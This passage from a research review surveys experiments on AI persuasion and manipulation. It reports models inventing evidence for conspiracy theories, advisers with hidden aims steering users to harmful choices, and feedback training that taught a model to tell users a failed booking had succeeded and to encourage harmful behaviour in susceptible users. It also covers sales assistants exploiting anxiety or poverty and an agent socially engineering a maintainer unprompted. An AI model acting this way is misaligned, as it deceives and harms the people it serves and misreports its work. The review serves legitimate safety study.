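Among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, larger ones were reliably more persuasive. Among commercial models, which their developers had trained by various undisclosed methods, size made no reliable difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok-3 (9.1), which are probably much larger. Its effect differed by 3.5 points from that of another version of GPT-4o. The two versions are probably the same size, so the difference presumably came from OpenAI's post-training. It is slightly larger than the 3.2 points that the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

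Talking with the models also moved opinion more than reading a 200-word message from them. The gain was 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 points for GPT-4.5, which is about half the effect of the GPT-4.5 message. Argyle and colleagues had found no such gain in their smaller experiments. But their messages moved people by only about 3 points, so a gain of half that size would have been about 1.5 points, which is at the edge of what they could reliably detect.

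### Training a model to persuade

The researchers tried two kinds of persuasion training. In one, open models learned to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This made no detectable difference to how persuasive the models were.

The other used the reward model, a version of GPT-4o that had learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move, given the conversation up to that point. At every turn of a new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. In the notation of the adaptation loop, where hₜ is the conversation so far and r is the reward model's prediction:

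aₜ = the candidate a with the highest r(hₜ, a)

When Tom told the choir's chatbot that Tuesdays were awkward, the persuading model might have drafted one reply that reassured him about his voice, another that listed the health benefits of singing, and a third that asked about Tuesdays. The reward model would have scored all three, and Tom would have seen only the highest-scoring one. The system can do this without an explicit description of what Tom believes. It also doesn't require changing the persuading model, because the method only adds a reward model to choose among its replies.

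With this judge, the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to about 9. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report that post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%, apparently referring to this rise. The judge made the small model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so someone with little money could build an equally persuasive model and avoid a large developer's safeguards. Commercial models gained much less, perhaps because their draft replies were so similar that choosing among them made little difference.

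### Instructions and personal data

The researchers also gave each model one of eight sets of instructions. The basic set told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Others recommended an approach, such as telling stories or pointing out that similar people already agreed. The most successful set told the model to supply facts and evidence, which raised the average effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points, an increase of 27%.

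Two approaches did worse than the basic instructions. One was moral reframing, which connects the argument to the person's own values. The other was deep canvassing, in which the persuader first asks about the person's views and listens. Both seem to require closer attention to the individual than presenting facts does.

Personalisation took three forms. Some models received the person's starting opinion and their written explanation of it. Others were trained on conversations that included this information and nine further facts, such as age, gender and party. In the third, the reward model used all of this information to choose replies. Across the three methods, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than 1.

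The smaller experiments on profiles were unlikely to detect a gain of this size. Models without personal data could still adapt to what people wrote during the conversation.

### More claims, less accuracy

To find out why information worked, the researchers had GPT-4o identify every checkable claim, 466,769 in all. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when instructed to use information, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects between experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

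The number of claims doesn't explain the reward model's success very well. The reward model made open models 2.32 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the added claims would account for about 0.35 points. Unless each claim was far more persuasive than usual in these conversations, most of the gain must have come from something else about the replies the reward model chose.

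Another version of GPT-4o, with access to web search, rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated closely with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84). 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The same instruction cut GPT-4.5's share from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The reward model lowered the share by about 2 percentage points in open models. The newer version of GPT-4o was about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older one.

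The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make information up, it became no more persuasive. That test was weak, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points, but in a broader comparison of conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims weren't more persuasive either. Models pushed to produce many facts may make false claims because they run out of accurate ones.

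Conversations that combined the most persuasive settings shifted opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. In these conversations, the models made an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across the study. That is about seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one across the study.

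### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used the information instructions to compare AI models with human persuaders in four experiments from October 2025 to May 2026. The experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten UK policies by text with either a human or one of several leading models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers didn't tell them which one they were talking to.

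| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The tournament had started with 1,154 people, and roughly the top tenth went on to face the AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies for debate, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

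The researchers estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and even the largest, 9.9 points, was four points below the AI's average. The AI also converted more opponents. Of the people who began opposed to the policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or attentive listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones based mainly on facts.

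The contest favored the AI in some ways. Human persuaders couldn't start typing before the other person had replied, and they couldn't paste in prepared text, as a campaigner texting voters could. They were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, so the results don't show how an AI would compare with a friend or a family doctor.

### Slowing the AI down

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and they made about 1.6 (54%) more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

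The researchers also limited the AI to replies of about 55 words, sent after about 92 seconds, to match the debaters' usual pace. With these limits, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The slowed AI could still read and answer every message, and its conversations lasted as many turns as before. Participants rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, by about 12 points out of 100 on each scale. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7 points.

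The number of claims also fell, from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the conditions in the first two experiments, the logarithm of the number of claims closely predicted persuasion (R² = 0.89), meaning that each doubling of claims went with roughly the same increase in persuasion. Going from 12 claims to 37, about 1.6 doublings, went with an increase of 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling.

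Going by the coaching figures, the debaters went from about 3 claims per conversation to about 4.6. The slowed AI made 12, or nearly 1.4 doublings more, so by the same arithmetic it should have beaten them by about 3.6 points, but it only tied. The debaters may have had some other strength that made up for having fewer facts, or the AI may have lost ground partly for reasons other than making fewer claims. The limit changed the length of the AI's replies, their speed and the number of claims all at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

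Accuracy again seemed to matter little to participants. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims (R² = 0.75). Participants who received a higher share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that the other party had lied or made things up (correlation of 0.05).

### From opinions to actions

In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a fundraising firm, to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

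The effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what participants did with it.

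Information may be less useful for getting people to act than for changing their opinions. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, effects on attitudes were almost unrelated to effects on signatures, and the instructions given to the models partly explain this. In the first experiment, telling a model to supply information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random mix of other instructions. But it raised the share of people who signed by 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the other instructions.

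In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight approaches. Information about the issue was among the best for attitudes and the worst for signatures:

| Approach | Extra people signing, per hundred |
|---|---|
| Free choice among all the approaches | 23.7 |
| Helping the person plan when and how to sign | 21.2 |
| Building up from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 |
| Information about the issue | 16.2 |

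Reports of learning followed the same pattern. Attitudes changed most in the conditions where people said they had learned most, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The correlations between reported learning and signatures were −0.15 and −0.16, which are indistinguishable from zero.

One likely reason is that most of the extra signatures came from existing supporters, who didn't need more evidence. Even so, having the conversation at all mattered more than which approach the model took. Giving people information about the issue gained 16 signatures per hundred, and the best approach gained only 7.5 more.

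Effects on other actions were smaller. In the first experiment, people gave about 8 pence more from a bonus worth between 50 pence and £4. They also made about two more clicks, out of a possible hundred, in a tedious task that earned money for the organisation behind the petition. That second result depended on one petition about child poverty.

Claude's success with donations doesn't necessarily conflict with this. Its instructions were to provide information, but about what a donation achieves rather than about the cause in general. Claude used only this approach, so the experiment can't show whether a different one would have raised more. Participants rated Claude above the canvassers on every persuasive technique in the questionnaire, and the widest gap was in helping them plan what to do.

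### Why earlier comparisons found a tie

The contest's result contradicts the overall finding of earlier research. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference between AI and human persuaders, with an average AI advantage of 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, that is about 0.6 points.

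Part of the explanation is that the meta-analysis covered models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as its search for studies ended in May 2025. The format may matter just as much. Seven of the twelve comparisons used single messages, which a person could take time to write, so the AI's speed was no advantage.

When Hölbling and colleagues analysed several features of the studies together, AI's persuasiveness relative to humans was about half a standard deviation higher in conversation than in single messages. They warn that an analysis with so many factors and only twelve results can easily produce patterns that aren't real. But *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), an experiment in Hebrew, found similar changes of opinion whether people read a text or chatted on Telegram, and whether the arguments came from an AI or a human. With 200 participants, it could easily have missed a difference of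 a few points.

Newer models have also been more persuasive than campaign advertising. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which had 19,145 participants, a conversation with an AI raised the share of participants who supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a short video of a human advocate. Anthropic's Claude models were generally the most persuasive and xAI's Grok models the least.

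In the same experiments, the researchers reused the information instructions from the 19-model study and found no overall benefit, which casts doubt on information as a general way to make AI more persuasive. The table shows the results for the newest models tested, as percentage-point changes in the share of people who took the AI's side.

| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to use information |
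|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 cited more sources and numbers when it was given the information instructions, but its persuasive effect fell by nearly half. The instructions probably displaced a more effective approach. Without them, GPT-5 was unusually likely to suggest something the person could do, such as calling a state representative. Across 4,790 conversations, such suggestions had the strongest link with changes of opinion.

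Asking about people's circumstances and responding directly to their points were both linked to more persuasion. Rebutting people was linked to less, and citing sources and numbers had no link. But these are correlations, and the causation could run the other way. For example, a model may suggest calling a representative because the person already sounds convinced, and it may rebut people who were never going to agree.

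### Why people argue less with an AI

Some of AI's advantage may come from how people behave towards it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An LLM wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more.

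Participants thought an AI was harder to persuade than a person, either because it couldn't really hold an opinion or because someone had fixed its position in advance, so arguing with it seemed pointless. But arguing makes people think of reasons for their own view, which strengthens it, so those who didn't argue were easier to persuade. When the researchers told participants that the AI could change its mind, the participants argued more and the AI's advantage over a person shrank. The advantage also shrank when participants wanted to persuade their partner, or when they received a message they couldn't answer. Tomaino doesn't give the size of these effects.

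Other research partly supports this account. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people contradicted an AI persuader in 29.2% of conversations and a human one in 38.9%. The comparison is rough because the AI figure combines four experiments and the human figure comes from one. Stanford Graduate School of Business's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes research by Tormala and Lu, who found that people are more open to an opposing message if they believe an AI wrote it. People see an AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

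Labeling a chatbot as AI doesn't always change how persuasive it is. In *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, Dolan (2025) reports an experiment in which a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories equally well whether they thought it was an AI or a human. The label may matter more for questions of taste, where people have to come up with their own reasons for a view, than for questions that evidence can settle.

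In the contest with experts, nobody told participants whether they were talking to an AI, but they may have guessed from its long, instant replies. Slowing the AI down made it seem more human, by 7.5 points out of 100. People may then have argued back more, which would be another reason its lead vanished. They also had more time to think of objections and fewer claims to answer.

### Quantity or responsiveness

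An AI might persuade people because it supplies a lot of relevant information or because it responds to what each person says. Costello, Pennycook and Rand combined both in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They suspected that earlier attempts to correct conspiracy theories had failed because the evidence wasn't compelling enough or didn't address the believer's own reasons. GPT-4 Turbo gave 2,190 believers detailed evidence tailored to their reasons, and their belief fell by about 20%. The result doesn't show whether the detail or the tailoring contributed more to the drop.

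Comparing a conversation with a short message has the same problem. Over seven rounds of replies, an AI can respond to the person, but it can also make far more claims than would fit in 200 words.

The slowed AI is a better test because it could still respond to people but could present much less information. Its lead over the debaters disappeared, so responsiveness alone probably doesn't give AI an advantage over skilled people, who can respond too. But the slowed AI still moved opinions by nearly 10 points, and the experiment doesn't show how much of that came from responding to what people said.

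The poor results of deep canvassing also seem to suggest that the advantage comes from the quantity of information. But a model that spends several turns listening has fewer left for its arguments, and a model instructed to use information can still choose facts that answer the person's last objection. The comparison shows that listening first is a disadvantage in a short conversation, but it doesn't show that responding to the person is useless.

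The best evidence in the 19-model study that responsiveness contributes to persuasion comes from the reward model, which scored each reply based on the conversation so far. It made open models much more persuasive with hardly any extra claims. It may have selected replies that suited the person, or a style that works on everyone. Testing a second reward model without access to the person's messages would help show which.

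People seem to like replies that use what they have said. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), participants who had changed their minds rated an AI's replies as persuasive 50% of the time when the AI used the participants' own stories, and 34% of the time when it appealed to logic. These ratings don't show which replies changed anyone's mind.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest three explanations for the strong link between the number of claims and persuasion. Each claim may add a little, people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case, or a long list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. If the last explanation is right, making many claims can partly replace responding to what the person says. The choir's chatbot could have dealt with Tom's real obstacle without asking about it, by telling him at the start that there were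 no auditions, that half the members couldn't read music, that parking was free and that children could do their homework next door.

A simple model shows how well this could work. If each claim has a probability q of being the one that persuades someone, then n claims include at least one such claim with probability:

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 5%, a figure made up for illustration, five claims succeed 23% of the time, 12 succeed 46% and 37 succeed 85%. A persuader who can make 37 claims in a quarter of an hour has little need to know which one matters. This could be why o3 did well with people in MindGames while asking them almost no questions. Someone who can make only five claims gains much more from choosing them well, which may be how the debaters kept up with an AI that made more than twice as many.

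A more direct experiment would keep the amount of information the same and remove only the tailoring to the participant. Each participant could receive replies that the model had written for someone else with the same starting opinion on the same issue, with references to remarks the participant never made edited out. If these worked nearly as well as replies written for the participant, the amount of information would be the better explanation. The experiment would need to count signatures or donations as well as opinions, because the answer could differ for people who already agree and only need a reason to act.

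## What happens when the claims are false or the aim is hidden

Making a model more persuasive tends to make it less accurate, but the models in those experiments were arguing for ordinary political positions. Spreading a falsehood might be harder, because true claims usually have more and better evidence behind them and people respond to the strength of an argument. However, a model that is free to invent evidence can make almost any case look strong, and few people check facts during a chat.

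### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans to test whether AI can strengthen or weaken belief in conspiracy theories. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, explained their doubts, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75 could continue, so everyone's confidence had room to rise or fall. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

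The first three experiments used GPT-4o and the fourth used newer models. The instructions allowed the model to make up evidence in all but the third. The table shows the average change in confidence, in points, and the share of the model's supporting claims that were false when it argued for the theory.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
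| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

When GPT-4o was free to lie, promoting a theory raised belief in it about as much as refuting it lowered belief. Removing the model's safeguards made little difference, because the standard version still tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. Among newer models, Claude was somewhat better at promoting theories than refuting them, and Gemini was somewhat better at refuting them, so the truth had no consistent advantage.

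Making more false claims didn't seem to help either. Of the three newer models in the table, Claude made the smallest share of false claims and raised belief the most, although its lead over Grok could be due to chance. The newer models wrote about 2,600 words per conversation, roughly twice as many as standard GPT-4o, which may partly explain their larger effects.

People didn't think less of the AI after the misleading conversations. In the first two experiments, they rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial than the one that refuted it, and they thought its arguments were better. They rated the two as about equally unbiased. Everyone had picked a theory they found partly credible, so an AI that refuted it was also challenging their judgement.

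Large changes of belief did seem to be more common toward the truth than away from it. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The rating scale may account for some of this difference. Participants started at an average of 55, so they had more room to fall than to rise, and nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40 points.

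Costello and colleagues also looked for characteristics that made people easier to persuade. People who trusted AI changed their views more, in either direction, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Age, race, religiosity and politics made no reliable difference, so a typical voter file would have been little help in choosing whom to mislead.

### Undoing the damage

Everyone who had talked to an AI that promoted their theory then read a notice saying that the AI might have used false information. They also had a second conversation, in which GPT-4o used the full transcript to rebut each false claim. In the first experiment, confidence in the theory then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second experiment, one participant's confidence that the government controls people's behaviour with chemicals sprayed from aircraft started at 49. It rose to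 99 after GPT-4o supplied made-up evidence, and fell to 10 after the correction.

The conditions for these corrections were unusually good. They came within minutes, from a system with access to exactly what the person had been told, and after an admission that the AI might have misled them. Someone who encounters a deceptive chatbot outside an experiment may never get any of this. Because the researchers had to correct every participant, their experiments can't show how long the false beliefs would otherwise have lasted.

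### Restricting a model to accurate claims

In the third experiment, GPT-4o was no longer allowed to invent evidence and was told to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This reduced the effect of its arguments for a theory from 11.9 points to 4.6, but hardly changed the effect of its arguments against one.

In 14.8% of the conversations in which GPT-4o was supposed to promote the theory, it made no real attempt to do so. It often began by setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and participants' confidence in the theory fell by an average of 14.4 points. In the remaining conversations it did promote the theory, but its effect was only roughly 7.6 points, 64% of the standard model's.

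Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the conversations in which the model didn't comply. Judging by their figures, though, weaker arguments seem to have mattered at least as much, since the fall from 11.9 points to 7.6 accounts for more than half of the total drop.

GPT-4o could mislead people even with accurate claims. Using true statements to create a false impression is called paltering. For example, governments have seeded clouds to make rain and have carried out secret experiments on their own citizens. Neither fact is evidence that aircraft are spraying mind-altering chemicals, but a model could present them together to make that claim sound more plausible. In the first three experiments, belief rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory. A fact-checker who judged each sentence separately could miss the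 deception in such a conversation.

Some models apply a similar restriction without special instructions. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 was allowed to lie, but in the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused outright in another 15.6%. Belief in those theories fell by 14.0 points on average. Developers can therefore build a model that largely resists this use, but the other three newer models mostly complied. The altered GPT-4o in the first experiment also shows that further training can remove a model's safeguards.

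Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After an AI argued against the theory, the proportion who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2. After an AI promoted the theory, the proportion who would post in support rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately consider possible. Nobody published anything, though, and a false belief can affect someone's decisions even if they never post about it.

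### An adviser with a hidden aim

Unlike an AI that openly argues for a conspiracy theory, an AI adviser can appear to be on a person's side while working for someone else. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 233 people, who each considered three invented situations. Some participants made financial choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and others chose how to handle an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend.

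For each situation, the researchers designed one option to be the best and three to be harmful. The harmful financial options were a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one with subscription fees that would eventually exceed it. The harmful emotional options were avoiding the problem, venting without trying to solve it, and blaming oneself.

Participants rated the options, talked to a GPT-4o assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again. They had one of three assistants:

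- **Neutral:** its instructions were to act in the user's interest.
- **Hidden aim:** it earned 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones and none for the best one. Its instructions also told it to reason about the user's beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions.
- **Hidden aim with tactics:** it had the same aim and instructions, plus a list of established manipulation tactics, such as guilt, charm and false urgency.

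All three also had the participant's scores from a short personality test. The table shows how often people's preferences shifted.

| Type of choice and shift | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, towards a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial, towards the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional, towards a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
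| Emotional, towards the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful financial shifts, 35.8% with the neutral assistant and 62.3% with the one that had a hidden aim, but the difference is large either way. Some of these shifts were from one harmful option to another, so not all of them started from a good decision.

The list of tactics didn't lead to more harmful shifts, but it may have made the assistant's hidden aim easier to notice. When participants described their impressions of the financial conversations, 28.9% of those whose assistant had the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those whose assistant had only the hidden aim. Nobody asked them about this directly, so others may have had suspicions they didn't mention. Most people still called the manipulative assistants helpful. For the assistant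 with only a hidden aim, 86.8% said this after financial conversations and 86.4% after emotional ones, compared with 97.5% and 87.1% for the neutral assistant.

The choices were role-played, which limits what the results can show. Participants played an imaginary customer with someone else's budget, and a bad decision had no consequences for them. The products were unbranded and unfamiliar, so participants had little to go on except a short description and the assistant's advice. People spending their own money might resist more. But Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone with a current physical or mental illness, and some of those people might have been easier to manipulate.

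The design can't show how much the tailoring mattered. Every assistant had the personality scores, and both manipulative ones were instructed to reason about the user's state of mind. An assistant that recommended the same harmful option to everyone, with the same arguments, might have been just as effective.

Akbulut and colleagues tested AI manipulation on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, who believed that a small bonus was at stake. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and instructed it either to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, or not to deceive anyone. In conversations about public policy, an AI judge found such techniques in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to use them and 8.8% when it was told not to deceive.

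Both versions changed more minds about policy than cards with one-sided arguments did, with no detectable difference between the two. On investments, both also got more people to put part of their bonus into their chosen funds than the cards did. On food supplements, neither reliably affected what people did, and only the version with manipulative techniques got more people to switch their preference than the cards did. The policy results fit Sabour and colleagues' conclusion that a model with a hidden aim doesn't need a list of manipulative techniques, but the supplement results suggest that this depends on the subject.

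Experiments of this kind also have to end by telling participants the truth. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), another experiment with undisclosed incentives, finished by telling participants what the chatbot had been trying to achieve, according to its ethics statement. Such experiments can measure whether people change their minds on the day, but not how months of advice from a dishonest assistant would affect them.

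### Manipulation learned from users' approval

In all these experiments, researchers gave the model its hidden aim, but a model can also manipulate people without being asked. The AI agent that used social engineering on a software maintainer during UK government testing in 2026 did so unprompted, according to Out-Law News.

Training can produce manipulation too. Companies can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users at no cost and use them to improve a model. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated this with Llama 3 8B, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. They repeated four steps:

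1. The model talked to a large number of simulated users.
2. Another LLM predicted how each user would rate the replies.
3. Training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.
4. The updated model talked to more users, and the process began again.

The reward measured the user's approval, not whether the user ended up better off. In one set of conversations, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted it. After training, the model often told them the booking had succeeded.

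In another set, users discussed a personal problem, such as the temptation to return to drugs. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice, but a susceptible group gave them to encouragement of harmful behaviour. The model received a short description of each user, which portrayed the susceptible users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

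Some invented approval rates show why. Suppose that susceptible users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and sensible advice 20% of the time, while other users approve of encouragement 10% of the time and sensible advice 80% of the time. If 2% of users are susceptible, the average approval is:

| What the model does | Calculation | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 0.02 × 20 + 0.98 × 80 | 78.8% |
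| Encourages everyone | 0.02 × 90 + 0.98 × 10 | 11.6% |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 0.02 × 90 + 0.98 × 80 | 80.2% |

A model that singles out susceptible users gains only 1.4 points of approval over an honest one, but training reinforces whatever behaviour scores highest. The company would see slightly better ratings, and all the harm would fall on 2% of users.

Williams and colleagues found the same targeting even when no description called anyone gullible and the two groups differed in other ways. A real system might pick up such differences from a user's earlier conversations or writing style, so it could learn whom to mislead without anyone defining a vulnerable group.

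Attempts to prevent the behaviour worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. Using another LLM to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying about the failed booking and talked users out of their trips instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also missed the problem when only 2% of users were susceptible, because the model behaved well with almost everyone.

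These results depend heavily on the simulated users. The researchers designed some of them to reward bad advice, so the experiments show what a model learns from such users, but not how common they are in reality. Evidence from real people is mixed. In the conspiracy experiments, participants rated the misleading AI higher than the honest one. In the experiment on decisions, participants called the neutral assistant helpful at least as often as the manipulative ones. People therefore rate a misleading model higher in some situations, especially when it agrees with what they already suspect.

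Later work suggests that the concern remains. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) notes that companies repeatedly retrain models on new user feedback, and cites OpenAI's disclosure that year about sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. It also shows that a few malicious users can plant false information in a model through their ratings alone, so users can manipulate models too. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, raises a related concern about training models to satisfy short-term preferences. In long-running studies, people came to seek more companionship from AI while enjoying it less.

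A model that adapts to each person's preferences could also change them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for such models but acknowledges that they might gradually steer people towards whatever is commercially or politically valuable. The system would then seem to be giving people what they want, even though it had influenced their preferences. The paper predicts this effect but does not measure it.

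### Using a customer's weakness in a sale

Models can now single out vulnerable people without special training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer service assistants with company instructions that the customer couldn't see. In one example, an airline customer who was very short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund every time. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to choose the voucher.

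For each of 540 everyday decisions, the researchers found out which of two options each model preferred, then told it to promote the other. In each message, the customer either mentioned one difficulty, such as anxiety or a lack of money, or said the opposite, for instance that money wasn't an issue. Two other LLMs judged whether the reply used the customer's situation to push the company's option.

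A model might use any personal detail in a sales pitch, so the researchers had to separate targeting of weakness from ordinary salesmanship. Write e for the percentage of replies that use the customer's situation in this way. Then:

targeting = (e with goal − e without goal, for customers with the difficulty) − (e with goal − e without goal, for customers without it)

Suppose a sales goal raises e from 5% to 25% for customers who are short of money, and from 2% to 12% for those who aren't. The targeting effect is the difference between the two increases, 20 − 10 = 10 percentage points.

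Across the nine open models, the real figure was 10.4 points for a lack of money and 6.7 for anxiety. But the models didn't exploit every weakness. They used a customer's lack of knowledge slightly less often than its opposite, and having nobody to talk to made no difference. When the instructions offered the model points for success and told it to consider what the customer believed, wanted and feared, the effects rose to 15.8 for a lack of money and 11.6 for anxiety. The instructions added both elements at once, so the increase can't be attributed to either alone.

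The models also changed their approach to suit each customer's difficulty. They usually offered anxious customers relief from worry, and told customers without much money that the purchase was a saving or an investment. This in-conversation adaptation happens in a single reply and needs no profile, because the customer supplies the relevant fact.

Of the 15 models, 14 pushed the company's option, and 12 used customers' anxiety or lack of money to do it. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted that option in no more than 2.1% of its replies. GPT-5.4-mini did promote it, but used customers' lack of money less often than their having plenty of it. In one case it advised a customer who was short of money not to buy the seat selection it was supposed to sell. The newest Gemini model in the test had targeting effects of 21.6 points for money and 19.4 for anxiety, so newer models aren't necessarily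 safer.

Jiang and colleagues used invented customers and looked at only one reply to each. They measured what the assistants wrote, not whether anyone would have followed the advice. A real customer who wanted the refund could have objected, forcing the assistant to give in or try another argument.

### Persuasion in everyday advice

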